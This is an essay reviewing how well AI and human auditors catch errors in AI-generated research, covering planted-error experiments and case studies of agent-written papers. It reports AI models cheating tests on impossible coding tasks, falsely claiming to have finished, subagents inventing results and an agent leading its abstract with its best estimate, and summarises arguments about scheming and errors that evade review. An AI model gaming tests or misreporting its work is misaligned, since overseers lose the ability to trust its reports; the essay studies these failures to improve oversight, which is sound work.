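This reply is right, and the argument should not be read as limiting what an AI auditor can find. A capable language model has read a great deal of science and could question the power of six small tests, but that would be conceptual review. Background knowledge also settles the question only if it includes the missing fact. An auditor who knows that toxicity databases are often wrong has reason to distrust the perfect score, but still doesn't know whether this database is wrong on 200 items.

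Some of Dong's results suggest that AI auditors find fewer faults when they lack a standard to check against. Dong gave them short programs with hidden faults, and three groups of auditors missed 57 of these programs entirely. Two AI raters judged that in 44 of the 57, the written specification did not determine the right answer. This evidence is only suggestive, because the raters made their judgments after the fact and auditors flagged many other faulty programs with equally vague specifications.

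Researchers can also add the standard to the record themselves. In the toxicity study, they could deliberately alter 200 database entries and run everything again. The score would still be 1,000 out of 1,000. A simple script could then flag the study because its score stayed the same when the supposedly correct answers changed. This control replaces a judgment about circular scoring with an automatic check, but it doesn't measure the program's real accuracy.

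A plan written in advance can also give reviewers a standard for checking the conclusion. In one study described in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, an AI agent wrote a rule, before it saw the results, for when its finding would need qualification. It also planned controls that replaced the real input with a scrambled version. These controls produced changes as large as the real input did, but the draft's abstract presented the gain without applying the rule. A reviewer could check the abstract against that rule. Without it, they might have had to argue about how large a gain deserved attention.

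*OmniScientist* (2026) describes a system that enforces such commitments in code. Its agent can't finish the idea stage until it has supplied a research question, a hypothesis, an experiment protocol and a falsification criterion (a result that would count against the hypothesis). Later checks cover the analysis and the claims. Over 36 runs, two thirds of all rejections concerned the selection of results, as when a draft treated a non-significant analysis as a finding. Only one rejection concerned where a number came from. Automatic checks can therefore catch problems with the selection of results as well as invented figures.

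But the rule for the idea stage requires only that the fields are not empty. The researchers in the toxicity study could have written that they would reject their program if it scored below 95%. This looks like a proper falsification criterion and would pass the check, but the program could never fail it, and someone would still have to notice that. *From Prose to Properties* concedes the same limit in its own method of testing research claims. Reviewers can inspect which tests the researchers declared, but they may not notice a missing one, so a passing verdict does not certify the claim.

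Controls also depend on assumptions. Scrambling an input is informative only if it removes the relevant information and leaves everything else unchanged. Someone has to judge whether it did, but at least that judgment comes early. Peng (2015), in *Is Reproducibility as Effective as Disclosure?*, complained that reproducibility comes at the end of the research process, too late to prevent poor work. A plan or control is useful partly because researchers have to think about what would prove them wrong before they have a result to defend.

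When the record can't settle whether there is an error, someone has to gather more evidence, and AI scientist systems seldom do this. Ding and colleagues rated nine systems as running closed loops, in which results feed back into further research. Seven of them only re-run work mechanically, and no one external has checked the developers' claim about an eighth. The ninth, the only one with outside validation, predates agents built on language models.

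### Whether machine errors are harder to spot

The argument so far applies equally to research done by humans and by machines, but *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, May 2026) argues that the difference matters a great deal. The paper concerns alignment research, which tries to ensure that AI systems act as people intend. Under the plan it examines, AI agents would do more and more of this research, and the results would feed into an estimate of the probability that the next AI model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective).

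They consider what honest mistakes could do, leaving aside deliberate sabotage. They worry about "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One example is deciding what an experiment on a weaker model implies about a stronger one. Much of conceptual review consists of such tasks.

The main reason given is optimization pressure. Developers train models on human approval, which discourages the mistakes that people notice and leaves the ones they miss. For example, suppose a model makes 50 obvious errors, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 50 subtle ones, which they catch 10% of the time. Reviewers catch half of the errors overall. If training removes each kind of error at the rate reviewers catch it, 5 obvious and 45 subtle errors remain, and reviewers catch only 18% of those.

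The remaining errors are harder to spot, as Bowkis and colleagues argue, but the number that gets past reviewers has fallen from 50 to 41. Research would become less reliable after review only if something else changed. Training might create new subtle errors, for example by making weak arguments more persuasive, or the model might produce more research. At ten times the volume, 410 errors would get through even if reviewers worked as carefully as before. Bowkis and colleagues expect that pressure to review quickly would make them less careful. They conclude only that AI-generated alignment research could contain more errors after review than equivalent human work.

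Shared errors can also undermine a body of evidence, even when each paper is reasonable. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a model is safe but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. If each paper had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten were wrong would be one in ten billion. If they share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong could be 10%. Agents are prone to shared errors because they often have the same training data and even the same underlying model. An AI auditor trained much like the researcher may also overlook the same things.

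Bowkis and colleagues also expect "alien mistakes", which people would rarely make and so might not look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model under test that it is being tested. An artifact audit could find this mistake because the name is in the files, but only if the auditor considers what the tested model can see. They add that future research may rest on arguments no human can follow.

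The paper makes an argument and contains no experiment of its own, so its evidence about current models comes from elsewhere. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported in 29% of samples that it had finished. These figures show that models can produce misleading work when a task is too hard, but not that such work is harder to detect than human errors. The testers did detect it, helped by knowing that the tasks were impossible. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are relatively easy to catch.

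The paper therefore does not test the comparison with human researchers. Humans also write to please reviewers. Training on approval plausibly has a stronger effect, but the paper measures neither. It proposes some relevant experiments. In one, a team would prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team would try to find them with AI help. In another, agents would continue a finished research project from its logs without knowing how it turned out, and researchers would compare the agents' performance with humans'.

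The argument is strongest for alignment, where a mistake might go unnoticed until a dangerous model is released. Bowkis and colleagues point out that in most fields, later experiments or practical failures tend to expose mistakes that reviewers missed. If an AI-written paper credits the wrong component for a gain in accuracy, other people will probably run into trouble when they try to use that component.

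Optimization pressure can affect artifact audits as well as human approval. If developers reward AI scientist systems for passing fidelity checks, fidelity errors should become rarer. A larger share of the remaining errors would be ones that auditors can detect only with an outside standard or that the record leaves undetermined. Clean audits would become more common, but each would give an auditor less reason to believe that the rest of the study was sound.

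## Experiments that test auditors on known errors

Scoring an auditor on ordinary research is hard because nobody has a full list of the errors in it. Researchers therefore build test studies whose errors they know, usually by planting them. They can then count how many errors an auditor finds and how often it objects to sound work. The results apply only to the kinds of error in the test.

### Four pitfalls in a symbol puzzle

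In September 2025, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah published *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, which compares an auditor that reads only the manuscript with one that also has the logs and code. They began by looking for mistakes that AI scientist systems make on their own. They gave The AI Scientist and a similar system, Agent Laboratory, a puzzle they had invented, so that the systems could not have seen it in their training data. Each item is a row of colored shapes, and a hidden rule decides whether to accept it. For example, the rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The systems had to design and test a method that learns the rule from examples. Luo and colleagues looked for four pitfalls:

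- Inappropriate benchmark selection, or testing a method on datasets that flatter it. The systems had to choose 4 of 20 datasets without knowing how hard each was. Agent Laboratory usually took the first four on the list. The AI Scientist made 47% of its choices from the easiest of five levels when it could see the best earlier scores, and 18% when it couldn't.
- Data leakage, or letting test data influence training. The researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that an honest method could hardly score above 80% or 70%. Neither system peeked at the test data, but both sometimes used a smaller or invented dataset without mentioning it in the paper.
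- Metric misuse, or reporting whichever measure looks best. The systems could choose between two equally sound measures, one of which the researchers had pushed down with wrong labels. Neither system seemed to favor the flattering measure, although Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which one the instructions listed first.
- Post-hoc selection bias, or trying many versions and reporting the one with the best test score. The researchers took five candidate results and reversed their test scores, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation scores had the best test score. The AI Scientist chose that candidate 49% of the time. It had never chosen it before the reversal.

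The researchers then tested the auditor on 200 studies for each pitfall, half of which contained it. They planted the pitfalls that the systems had rarely or never produced themselves.

| Pitfall | Does the record settle it? | Correct verdicts from the paper alone | Correct verdicts with logs and code | False alarms with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | Yes, the code shows which data the model trained on | 45.5% | 80% | 22% |
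| Post-hoc selection bias | Yes, if the log includes every run | 53.5% | 70% | 27% |
| Metric misuse | Partly; whether a measure fits the research goal is a matter of judgment | 49% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Inappropriate benchmark selection | Partly; someone has to know which datasets represent the task well | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| All four | | 51% | 74% | 30% |

Logs and code clearly help, but detecting the last two pitfalls requires a standard from outside the record. Luo and colleagues built that standard into the experiment by ranking the 20 datasets by difficulty and giving the auditor the full list of alternatives in its prompt. In ordinary research, nobody has such a ranking. Even with this help, the auditor wrongly objected to 42% of the acceptable dataset choices, its highest false-alarm rate for the four pitfalls.

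The auditor did not have to judge whether a study's question was worth asking or whether a sound result had been interpreted correctly. The researchers supplied the puzzle that every study was about. A study could avoid all four pitfalls and still conclude that its method "reasons about symbols" when the method had only learned which shapes are common.

The 51% also needs careful reading. The researchers planted data leakage by changing the code and altering the logs to match. They don't mention changing the paper, so the auditor that saw only the paper probably had nothing to find. The auditor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fairly small model from early 2025. A current model would probably do better with the logs, but no model could detect the leakage from a paper that contains no sign of it.

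The auditor also had help that reviewers lack, since each prompt named the pitfall to look for and listed rules for recognizing it. (The prompt printed for post-hoc selection ends with a question about data leakage instead, perhaps because of a copying mistake.) Half of the studies were flawed. If only one paper in ten had a given pitfall, more than three quarters of the flags from an auditor with the same overall error rates would be wrong.

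The experiment supports Luo and colleagues' call for journals and conferences to require logs and code, at least for errors like the four they tested. It can't show that logs and code could replace the paper, because the auditor given them also had the paper.

### Altered claims and faulty results

A later experiment found a much larger benefit from giving the auditor a full record. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves every query, result and version of its code. The researchers took 50 claims from the system's report on classifying variable stars and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. An auditor based on GPT-5.6-Sol then tried to find the altered claims. Its F1 score was 0.965 with the full record and 0.268 with the report alone. F1 combines the share of errors an auditor finds with the share of its flags that are correct,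 and a perfect score is 1. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so the auditor without the record probably flagged very few.

How the record was organized also mattered. The same model did worse on the records of two other research systems. For one of these systems, the altered report was missing a warning that the same validation data had been used both to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three auditors that checked this report missed the change because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

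Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour each to find planted errors in a paper. The four who had only the paper and the code found an average of 0.25 errors each. The other four, who also had the full record and an AI agent to search it, found an average of 3.5. The experiment can't separate the effect of the record from that of the AI agent. Still, the first group's result is discouraging for any plan that gives human reviewers only the paper and the code.

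Both experiments planted fidelity errors, which misrepresented what was in the code or logs. Queen and colleagues note that the claims test measures how well auditors find errors in research traces, not whether the science is correct.

Dong's three studies from November 2026 tested auditors on scientific code, results and data. Dong preregistered all three, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before making any model calls. The main auditor and the model that wrote the code came from different companies. The main auditor read each program eight times and each report or data table four times. An item counted as flagged if any reading found a fault serious enough to block it.

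| What the model checked | How Dong knew the truth | Faulty items flagged | Sound items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs for single steps of research problems | Numerical tests written by scientists | 73% of 81 | 36% of 150 |
| Short reports whose errors also appeared in the log and results file | Re-execution of the program | 23 of 25 | 12 of 74 |
| Data tables of 120 rows | Faults that Dong inserted | 65 of 140 | 4 of 140 |

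The figures for code depend heavily on how Dong described the task. The first instructions gave the whole research problem, although each program was meant to solve only one step. The auditor then flagged 88% of the faulty programs but also 69% of the correct ones, sometimes because a program did not solve the rest of the problem. The figures in the table come from a second version of the instructions, which named the step. Some of the programs counted as faulty may in fact be correct, since other researchers have found contradictory instructions and overly strict tests in this benchmark.

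In the study of results, the model often found errors by working out the correct answer from the code. One report gave a value of 1,000 for a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and the model calculated that the value should be 1. It could do this because the code determined the correct value.

In that study, the model raised 12 flags on items that were supposed to be sound. Dong read them and found that 8 identified real mistakes in Dong's own test materials. Some of the reports, for instance, said that a program had read its inputs from a file when the inputs were written into the code. This problem will be worse for anyone who plants conceptual errors, because it is harder to confirm that a study's framing is sound than that its statement about an input file is true.

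A simple program did better than the model on the data tables. Dong wrote it from the description of each dataset, with rules such as the allowed range of a column. It flagged 92 of the 140 faulty tables and none of the sound ones. The model found some faults that the program missed, and together they flagged 112. The model flagged one table because it gave an average radius of 1.6 for three atoms whose radii span 135 picometers, which is impossible. The model missed all 20 tables with duplicated rows and all 20 in which Dong had shuffled part of the column to be predicted.

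Dong's studies did not test conceptual review. Scientists had already posed the problems and divided them into steps, and each report was a single paragraph stating what the program had computed. The auditors never had to decide whether a hypothesis made sense, whether a dataset suited the question or whether a conclusion overstated the results.

### Checking a study against a reference paper

ABE-Ralph, an audit framework from August 2026, comes closer to conceptual review. *Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to check whether an AI agent's attempt to reproduce a published study really tests that study's claim. Before the agent starts, the framework turns the paper into a "contract" that lists the paper's claims, datasets, baselines, essential components and expected results. One contract is for a paper on dense passage retrieval, a way of finding text that answers a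 question. Under this contract, the method should beat keyword search and, for about 78% of questions, return a relevant passage among the first 20 results. The reproduction fails if keyword search does as well or better.

The framework then makes three checks. The first compares numbers. If *m* and *b* are the scores of the method and the baseline in the new run, and *m*\* and *b*\* are the scores in the paper, the run passes when

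sign(*m* − *b*) = sign(*m*\* − *b*\*) and |*m* − *m*\*| / |*m*\*| ≤ ε,

where ε is a tolerance set in advance. In other words, the method must win or lose as it did in the paper, by roughly the same score. The second check has a language model judge whether the report bears out the paper's claims, and the third searches the code for the essential components. The pseudocode for the first check is much weaker than the formula. It only looks for the expected dataset and method names in the results file, which leaves most of the comparison to the language model.

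Yu and colleagues applied the framework to 30 reproductions in 12 areas of machine learning. Thirteen passed every check. Among the other 17, the most common problem was an incomplete experiment, which is a fidelity error, as were many of the other problems. In one run, for example, the log was enough to show that all nine attempts at continuous control tasks (such as making a simulated robot walk) had crashed, but the report claimed success on them because the method had worked on a simpler task.

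Four runs had a more conceptual fault, which Yu and colleagues call "scale-driven conclusion inversion". One of them concerned the Vision Transformer, an image-recognition network that relies on pretraining on a very large set of images. The agent skipped the pretraining and trained the network on a small dataset, where older convolutional networks beat it. Even if the code ran correctly and the report was accurate about all this, it would be wrong to conclude that the original claim was false, because the experiment was too small to test it.

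An auditor with only the files would need to know the field to see a conceptual error in the design. The reference paper provides that knowledge by describing the conditions under which the method should work and the result to expect. Software can then look for the error as a mismatch between two documents.

However, a reproduction that correctly refuted the paper would look much the same. In another of the four runs, a shallower version of U-Net, a network for medical images, did better than the full version. Yu and colleagues count this as an inverted conclusion, but the shallower version may actually be better on small datasets. The framework sorts failures into types partly by searching for phrases. One pattern matches any text in which "baseline" comes before "outperform", so a valid negative result could match it.

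The count of 17 failures also comes from the framework's own alarms. Without independent labels for the 30 runs, it can't be used to calculate a detection rate or a false-alarm rate.

Much of the help from a reference disappears when the research is new. Yu and colleagues tried ABE-Ralph's "discovery mode", which is designed for such work, on 23 tasks, and it matched or beat the best known result on five. In this mode the agent reads a description of the problem instead of a contract drawn from a paper, and the framework skips the check for essential components. An external program scores the result. When a solution does poorly, the score doesn't show whether the hypothesis was false or the experiment was too small.

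The AI Scientist's study of arithmetic expressions has this difficulty. No reference paper showed how large a network or how varied a dataset the system's new penalty would need, so an auditor could not have caught an inverted conclusion by comparing the study with earlier work. Papers on similar methods might have given some guidance, but someone would have had to judge how similar they were.

### Planted errors of interpretation

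A few experiments have planted conceptual errors. *ScientistCrew* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) describes a team of 30 AI agents that writes papers from finished experiments. One agent lists the claims that the results support, and another, the auditor, checks the draft's sentences against that list. To test the auditor, Nguyen and Bagci rewrote six claims in a finished paper to go beyond the evidence, without changing any numbers. One rewritten sentence called a difference significant when it wasn't, and another extended a result from one dataset to two. The auditor flagged all six in each of three trials. It also checked 19 unaltered claims in each trial and raised only two false alarms in total.

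These are errors of interpretation, but they are fairly easy to catch because the record shows directly that a difference was not significant or that a comparison never took place. The auditor also had the ledger in every trial, so the test doesn't show how much the ledger helped.

A less formal comparison suggests that giving an auditor the ledger can make it miss errors. Nguyen and Bagci write that an auditor that relies on the ledger "inherits the blind spots of the claims". Two people checked five finished papers by hand, two from ScientistCrew and three from a single AI agent. They found only one wrong number among 618, but five sentences that claimed more than the study had tested. One paper wrote about "linear classifiers" in general, though the study had tested only logistic regression. ScientistCrew's auditor had approved a sentence like this because it matched a ledger claim about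 logistic regression. Without the ledger, the same auditor flagged the sentence.

This example is one sentence from one paper, and the ledger is an agent's summary of the evidence, not the raw logs. But an artifact audit could plausibly go wrong this way. After finding a matching entry, the auditor apparently did not check how far the result generalized. Nguyen and Bagci then made the ledger list what the study had not tested. The revised auditor caught four of the five overreaching sentences, compared with three for the original. Nguyen and Bagci had seen those sentences before writing the new rules, so the improvement may not carry over to other papers.

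Other experiments plant flaws but don't vary what the auditor can see. Dong cites work by Chelate and Heuer (2026), in which language models nearly always detected planted flaws in statistical workflows but also flagged 17% to 50% of the correct scripts. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) planted faulty logic in manuscripts and found that it had no significant effect on AI-written reviews.

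No published experiment seems to have planted errors in a study's question, framing or interpretation and then compared auditors who had the artifacts with auditors who had only the paper. The closest is Luo and colleagues' test of benchmark selection, where logs and code raised the detection rate from 67% to 87%. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one choice within a study whose question the researchers had fixed.

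A proper test would need at least three groups of auditors: one with the paper, one with the artifacts and one with both. It would also need flaws that experts agree are flaws, and *Tampered ML* (2026) offers a way to produce them. It takes experiment designs from published papers and inserts a realistic methodological flaw into each. Human reviewers see the original and altered designs side by side and choose the sounder one. After choosing, they learn what the flaw was and judge whether it is valid, ambiguous or invalid. Researchers could run the flawed designs that pass this review and give auditors the resulting code, logs and papers.

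## Case studies of sound code and unsound conclusions

Two sets of case studies from 2026 show, on a small scale, which mistakes AI agents make when nobody has tampered with their work. In both, agents carried out whole studies and left full records, and people or other models then examined the code and the conclusions. The case studies are useful because experiments with planted errors can't show which mistakes agents make on their own.

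### Five studies on questions an AI chose

Ko Fujimura's *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* reports on five consecutive runs of a research system. A person sets the research area in a sentence or two, and for these runs the area was a new technology applied to a societal problem. An agent running on gpt-6.1-sol then writes at least a dozen candidate questions, picks one, does the study on a laptop and writes the paper, all within 12 hours. Before the study begins, a second model, gpt-6-astra, criticizes the five best candidates.

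The reviewer of the first draft is also a model, Claude Opus 5.5. No person reviewed the five papers for the evaluation. The reviewer first reads only the title and question and writes down the answer it expects. Then, working from a copy of the draft and its records, it runs a script that regenerates the reported numbers, checks that the plans came before the results, searches for earlier work and writes a list of findings. The review therefore combines a fidelity check with a conceptual review. The research agent has two hours to respond.

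The reviewer reproduced the reported numbers in all five drafts and gave each draft 5 out of 5 for verifiability. In the last run, the regenerated paper was byte-for-byte identical to the submitted one. The reviewer still asked for major revisions to four drafts and minor revisions to the fifth. According to Fujimura, the reviewer's main criticism in every run concerned interpretation.

Run 014 was about finding places in the United States that had gained or lost tree cover within a year. The agent used satellite embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed by a model to summarize a year of images of each spot on the ground. A large change in these numbers may mean that trees have appeared or gone. The agent tested whether corrections based on reference and control data made this signal more accurate, and found no consistent improvement. The reviewer objected that there had been little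 to correct. If a distortion caused only 2% of the false alarms, for example, even a perfect correction would leave the other 98%, so a small improvement would be predictable and would be little evidence of how good the correction was.

The agent in run 015 studied weather forecasts. The forecasting center ECMWF runs its model many times from slightly different starting points, and the share of runs in which a town gets hotter than some threshold serves as the probability of that happening. Someone responsible for several towns may need to know how likely they are to get hot together. The agent found that the probabilities for single towns leave a wide range of possible answers, and that also knowing the probability for every pair of towns nearly determines the answer.

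The reviewer pointed out that much of this result follows from exact mathematical properties of a set of 50 forecasts. Suppose, for example, that each of three towns is hot in 15 of the 50 forecasts. All three could then be hot together in anywhere from 0 to 15 forecasts, a probability of 0% to 30%. If each pair of towns is hot together in 14 forecasts, the range is much narrower. Of the 15 forecasts in which the first town is hot, the second town is not hot in one and the third is not hot in one, so all three are hot in at least 13. They can't all be hot in more than 14, so the probability is either 26% or 28%. Weather data are needed only to find out how often real towns are hot in the same forecasts.

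The critic had warned before the study that this kind of narrowing follows from the mathematics and is not a finding, and the agent had accepted the point. The agent's instructions also told it to revise or drop any question whose main result would follow from definitions or from how the data were produced. Fujimura had added this check because reviewers of earlier runs had named that fault as their main criticism more often than any other. But the agent applies the check itself, and nothing enforces it.

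Run 016 tested whether surveyors estimating yearly changes in crop diversity on Swiss farmland should return to the same places or pick new ones. Returning gave much smaller errors in the agent's tests, although predicting no change did better still. As mentioned earlier, this study used one database of farmers' declarations for both the truth and the labels that surveyors were supposed to collect, which was the reviewer's main objection. Real surveyors sometimes misidentify crops. With an error rate of 5% per visit, about one unchanged field in ten would seem to have changed, which could reduce the advantage of returning.

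The agent had already avoided one problem of this kind. It had first planned to calibrate and validate its method with the same computer-classified map, but the critic objected that both steps would share the map's errors. The agent then switched to the declarations, which removed that circularity but introduced a milder one.

In run 017, the agent studied how the choice of training points affects the mapping of small wetlands. It had four estimates of the benefit of satellite embeddings, each from a different split of the data into training and test areas, and it led its abstract with the largest. It also left out of the abstract planned test conditions that had given different results. The agent reports in the revised paper a gain over ordinary seasonal imagery on the split it had planned, but adds that the gain did not carry over reliably from one mapping project to another.

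Run 018 led to the only finding that the reviewer rated critical. The study tested whether adding satellite embeddings to maps of terrain and surface water helps to match wetlands with similar water regimes. As described earlier, scrambled inputs changed the results as much as the real ones did, and the draft's abstract did not follow the agent's own rule for such a case. Changing only the random seeds had just as large an effect. After the review, the agent wrote that it had not established any gain from the embeddings.

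The reviewer had both the paper and the records, so we can't tell from the runs which of the two it needed. We can still ask what an auditor could probably have found in the files and what the auditor would have had to add.

| Run | What the code and records could show | What the auditor must add |
|---|---|---|
| 014 | How accurate the signal was before and after the corrections | The insight that a correction with little to correct will fail however good it is |
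| 015 | The formulas and the 50 forecasts | Enough probability theory to see which results the formulas guarantee |
| 016 | Both sets of labels come from one database | Knowledge that surveyors make mistakes in the field |
| 017 | All four estimates and the planned conditions | The ordinary rule that an abstract should not pick the best result |
| 018 | The control results and the agent's own rule | Almost nothing |

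Some errors can be settled from the record, some need an outside standard, and some are left open by the record. The errors in runs 017 and 018 are closest to the first class. Both abstracts are inconsistent with results in the same files, which a careful artifact audit should catch. One of these two errors was the most serious in the series, which counts in favor of such audits. The reviewer gave these two drafts 3 out of 5 for correctness and the other three 4 out of 5. The answers in two of those three were largely predictable, so a paper can evidently score well on correctness without telling its readers much.

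### What happened to the 40 findings

Across the five drafts, the reviewer made 1 critical, 25 moderate and 14 minor findings. The research agents adopted 29 of the 40 and partly adopted the other 11. They rewrote abstracts around the answer, restored planned conditions they had omitted and qualified their claims. The adoption figures come from the agents' own responses, and the reviewer did not look at the final versions to see whether the changes were good enough.

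Rewriting can fix an abstract that leads with the best of four numbers, but it can't make a predictable experiment informative, and two hours leave little time to design a new one. In run 016, for example, the final paper states as a limitation that it treats the declarations as perfectly repeatable, but readers still don't know how much smaller the benefit would be with real surveyors.

Two other models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, later read each final paper twice, without the code or records. In 19 of the 20 reviews, they judged the main answer "partly" predictable from the design. This suggests that the weakness survived the revisions and that a reader can see it without the code or records. The evidence is imperfect, because the agents had already rewritten the papers in response to a reviewer who did have the records. The two models disagreed about how much such faults matter. Gemini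 gave run 015 a score of 6 out of 10 both times and asked only for minor revisions, while Muse gave it 4 both times and once recommended rejection.

Fujimura acknowledges the limits of the evidence. The runs used only one research model, nobody has compared the system with and without its critic or reviewer, and a planned human evaluation has not been done. Fujimura had intended to exclude the first run, a pilot, but decided to count it after seeing the results of three others. Claude Opus 5.5 managed the runs, reviewed the drafts and wrote the first version of Fujimura's paper, which Fujimura then checked and revised.

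The phrase "sound code" needs two further qualifications. The reviewer reran the agent's own programs instead of writing new ones, and so may have missed some mistakes in them. Fujimura also describes only the leading finding of each run, and the other 35 findings may include ordinary coding or reporting errors.

### Two questions that human researchers had already studied

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had human experts judge the science in agent-written papers, a method they call shadow evaluation. They took the central question of each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. For each question, an agent got six days, $3,000 for calls to its language model and further credits for running experiments. The agent used Claude Opus 4.8 inside OpenClaw, a program that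 lets a model use tools and delegate work to subagents. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

The first question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's "persona", meaning its recurring patterns of behavior, by changing the model's weights, which are the numbers it learns in training. The agent's paper got an overall score of 2 out of 6, a rejection. The second question was how to build an alarm that goes off when a certain kind of prediction model becomes less accurate on new data. The agent's paper got 1 out of 6, a strong rejection.

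*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that members of the team read the raw model calls and all the code the agents had committed, and spent over a hundred hours on the logs. They found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments or data to make a conclusion more convincing. Before the experiment, seven of the team's collaborators had predicted that an agent would report its results selectively. Instead, the agents started with attractive claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case before the final draft. The agents also supplied a script to reproduce all the results.

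This search for deception was narrower than a full fidelity check. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper about the alarm, noticed while reading the manuscript that its main text and an appendix describe quite different rules for raising an alarm, and asked which rule had produced a key table. At most one description can be right for that table. The mismatch looks like an ordinary fidelity error.

### Hand-picked traits and a circular measure

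The agent studying personas trained language models to be more formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious or technical. For each trait, it computed how training changed the model's weights, which gives a direction in the space of possible weights. It reported that repeated training runs for the same trait gave similar directions and that different traits gave different ones. David Africa, an author of the original study, objected in the review that the five traits "appear hand-picked" and that the results did not hold when the agent extended the experiment to ten traits.

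An auditor could find the list of traits in the code, and perhaps find in the log when the agent settled on it. But the fault is in the choice of traits, and judging that choice requires some knowledge of the alternatives. Africa judged it by a standard from psychology. The review suggests OCEAN, a widely used set of five broad personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), or a set from an earlier paper. The human team had used OCEAN in *Persona Cartography* (2026).

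That standard is also questionable. In a summary of *Persona Cartography*, the team concedes that language models probably have important traits that human psychology doesn't cover, and describes a separate search for them. Still, a researcher who uses a list from elsewhere can't choose traits because they give tidy results.

Africa's second objection was that the agent's measure of each trait was "weak and potentially circular". The agent scored a trait mainly by counting how many of a model's words appeared on a list for that trait, and it had trained the models on text typical of the trait. A model could therefore score higher for formality because it had picked up a few words like "furthermore", without becoming more formal in any other way.

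This flaw is easier to see in the files than the choice of traits is. An auditor with the word lists and the training texts can count how many of the listed words appear in the texts, and a program could do the same once somebody thought to compare the two. The overlap is a fault only if being formal means more than using certain words, and whether it does is a question of construct validity.

The agent used language models as judges for some runs, but Africa found that it reported these poorly. The human team relied on judges much more heavily and calibrated them against a panel that people had validated. It also gave the models personality questionnaires. These may also be somewhat circular, since the models were trained to describe themselves as high or low in a trait, and questionnaires rely on self-description. But agreement between the questionnaires and the judges is more convincing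 than a word count.

Africa also lacked a control model trained on ordinary instructions, which would have shown what training does regardless of the trait. The human team had trained a control model for its own study, with instructions not to vary on any of the five traits. On one test, which counted how often a model apologized although it had been right, control training changed the model's behavior almost as much as training for agreeableness did. An auditor would not have found such a result in the agent's files, because the agent never ran that comparison.

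### A general claim from a few failures

The paper about the alarm concerned prior-fitted networks (PFNs), which are trained in advance on millions of artificial datasets. When given a new table with labels for only some rows, a PFN predicts the missing labels without further training. If the unlabeled rows come from a different population than the labeled ones, its accuracy can fall without anyone noticing. The task was to detect this drop without knowing the correct labels, using something specific to PFNs, and to avoid raising an alarm when the data had changed but the accuracy hadn't.

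The agent tested several of the network's internal signals, and none beat methods that don't use the network's internals. It concluded that no internal signal would do so. Nguyen called this "a huge leap" and a kind of "proof by example" fallacy, and wrote that it invalidated one of the paper's major contributions.

Readers can find this flaw using only the paper and elementary logic, since the paper includes both the failed signals and the general conclusion. The log strengthens the criticism, because the agent rejected all six approaches it considered within the first 14 hours, with more than four days left. It also tested them mostly on artificial changes to real datasets. Its own proposed alarm, which uses only the network's outputs, did much worse on real changes, where its score fell from 0.76 to 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

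It is a separate question whether the conclusion is false, and nothing in the agent's files could have answered it. In November 2026 the human team published its own detector. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, describe how it works:

1. Take some familiar rows with known labels, called the anchor, and a batch of new rows without labels.
2. Briefly retrain the last part of the network with two aims: to stay correct on the anchor, and to contradict its own first predictions on the new batch.
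3. Measure the error that remains on the anchor.
4. Do the same many times with batches that are known to be familiar, and raise the alarm if the new batch leaves an error lower than about 95% of these.

The two aims conflict more when the batch is familiar than when it comes from a different population, so the error on the anchor stays higher. The detector relies on gradients, which measure how a small change to each weight would alter the error. According to the task description given to the agent, these gradients were available.

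On the seven datasets where accuracy clearly dropped, the new detector's published rate of correct alarms averages 95% for one network, TabICL, and 77% for another, TabPFN. Useful internal signals therefore exist, and the agent gave up too early. Its weaker claim, that such signals don't beat simpler ones, is better supported, because a plain confidence score taken from the network's outputs also averages 95% on those datasets. On the seven datasets where the change did little or no harm, the new detector raised no alarm 57% of the time with TabICL and 47% with TabPFN, compared with 45% for the confidence score. Nguyen and colleagues claim the best balance between alarms and silence of all the methods they tested, which seems fair for TabICL on these averages but doubtful for TabPFN.

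The agent also claimed that no detector can pick up a change in the relation between inputs and labels when the inputs look the same as before. This one is true, since the two cases look identical without labels. But as in run 015, a few lines of reasoning would have been enough to establish it.

### Objections the agents had already received

The agents knew of most of these objections before they finished. Each could send its draft to a subagent that saw only the PDF and a NeurIPS review form. For the persona paper, the subagent called the traits "hand-picked" and "the friendliest possible case", and asked how a fixed word list could measure verbosity rather than topic. For the other paper, it objected that failing to find an advantage with six hand-designed statistics does not show that none exists.

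The AI reviewer found all three flaws from the manuscript alone, without code or logs. The human experts also seem to have worked mainly from the papers. Nguyen, for instance, only presumes that some of the technical clutter in the text came from the agent's repository.

The AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Nguyen praised the resulting paper for its honesty and its thorough account of its limitations, but gave it the lowest possible score. The agents could add a caveat that six failed signals may not represent all signals, but they would have needed a new design to produce a seventh.

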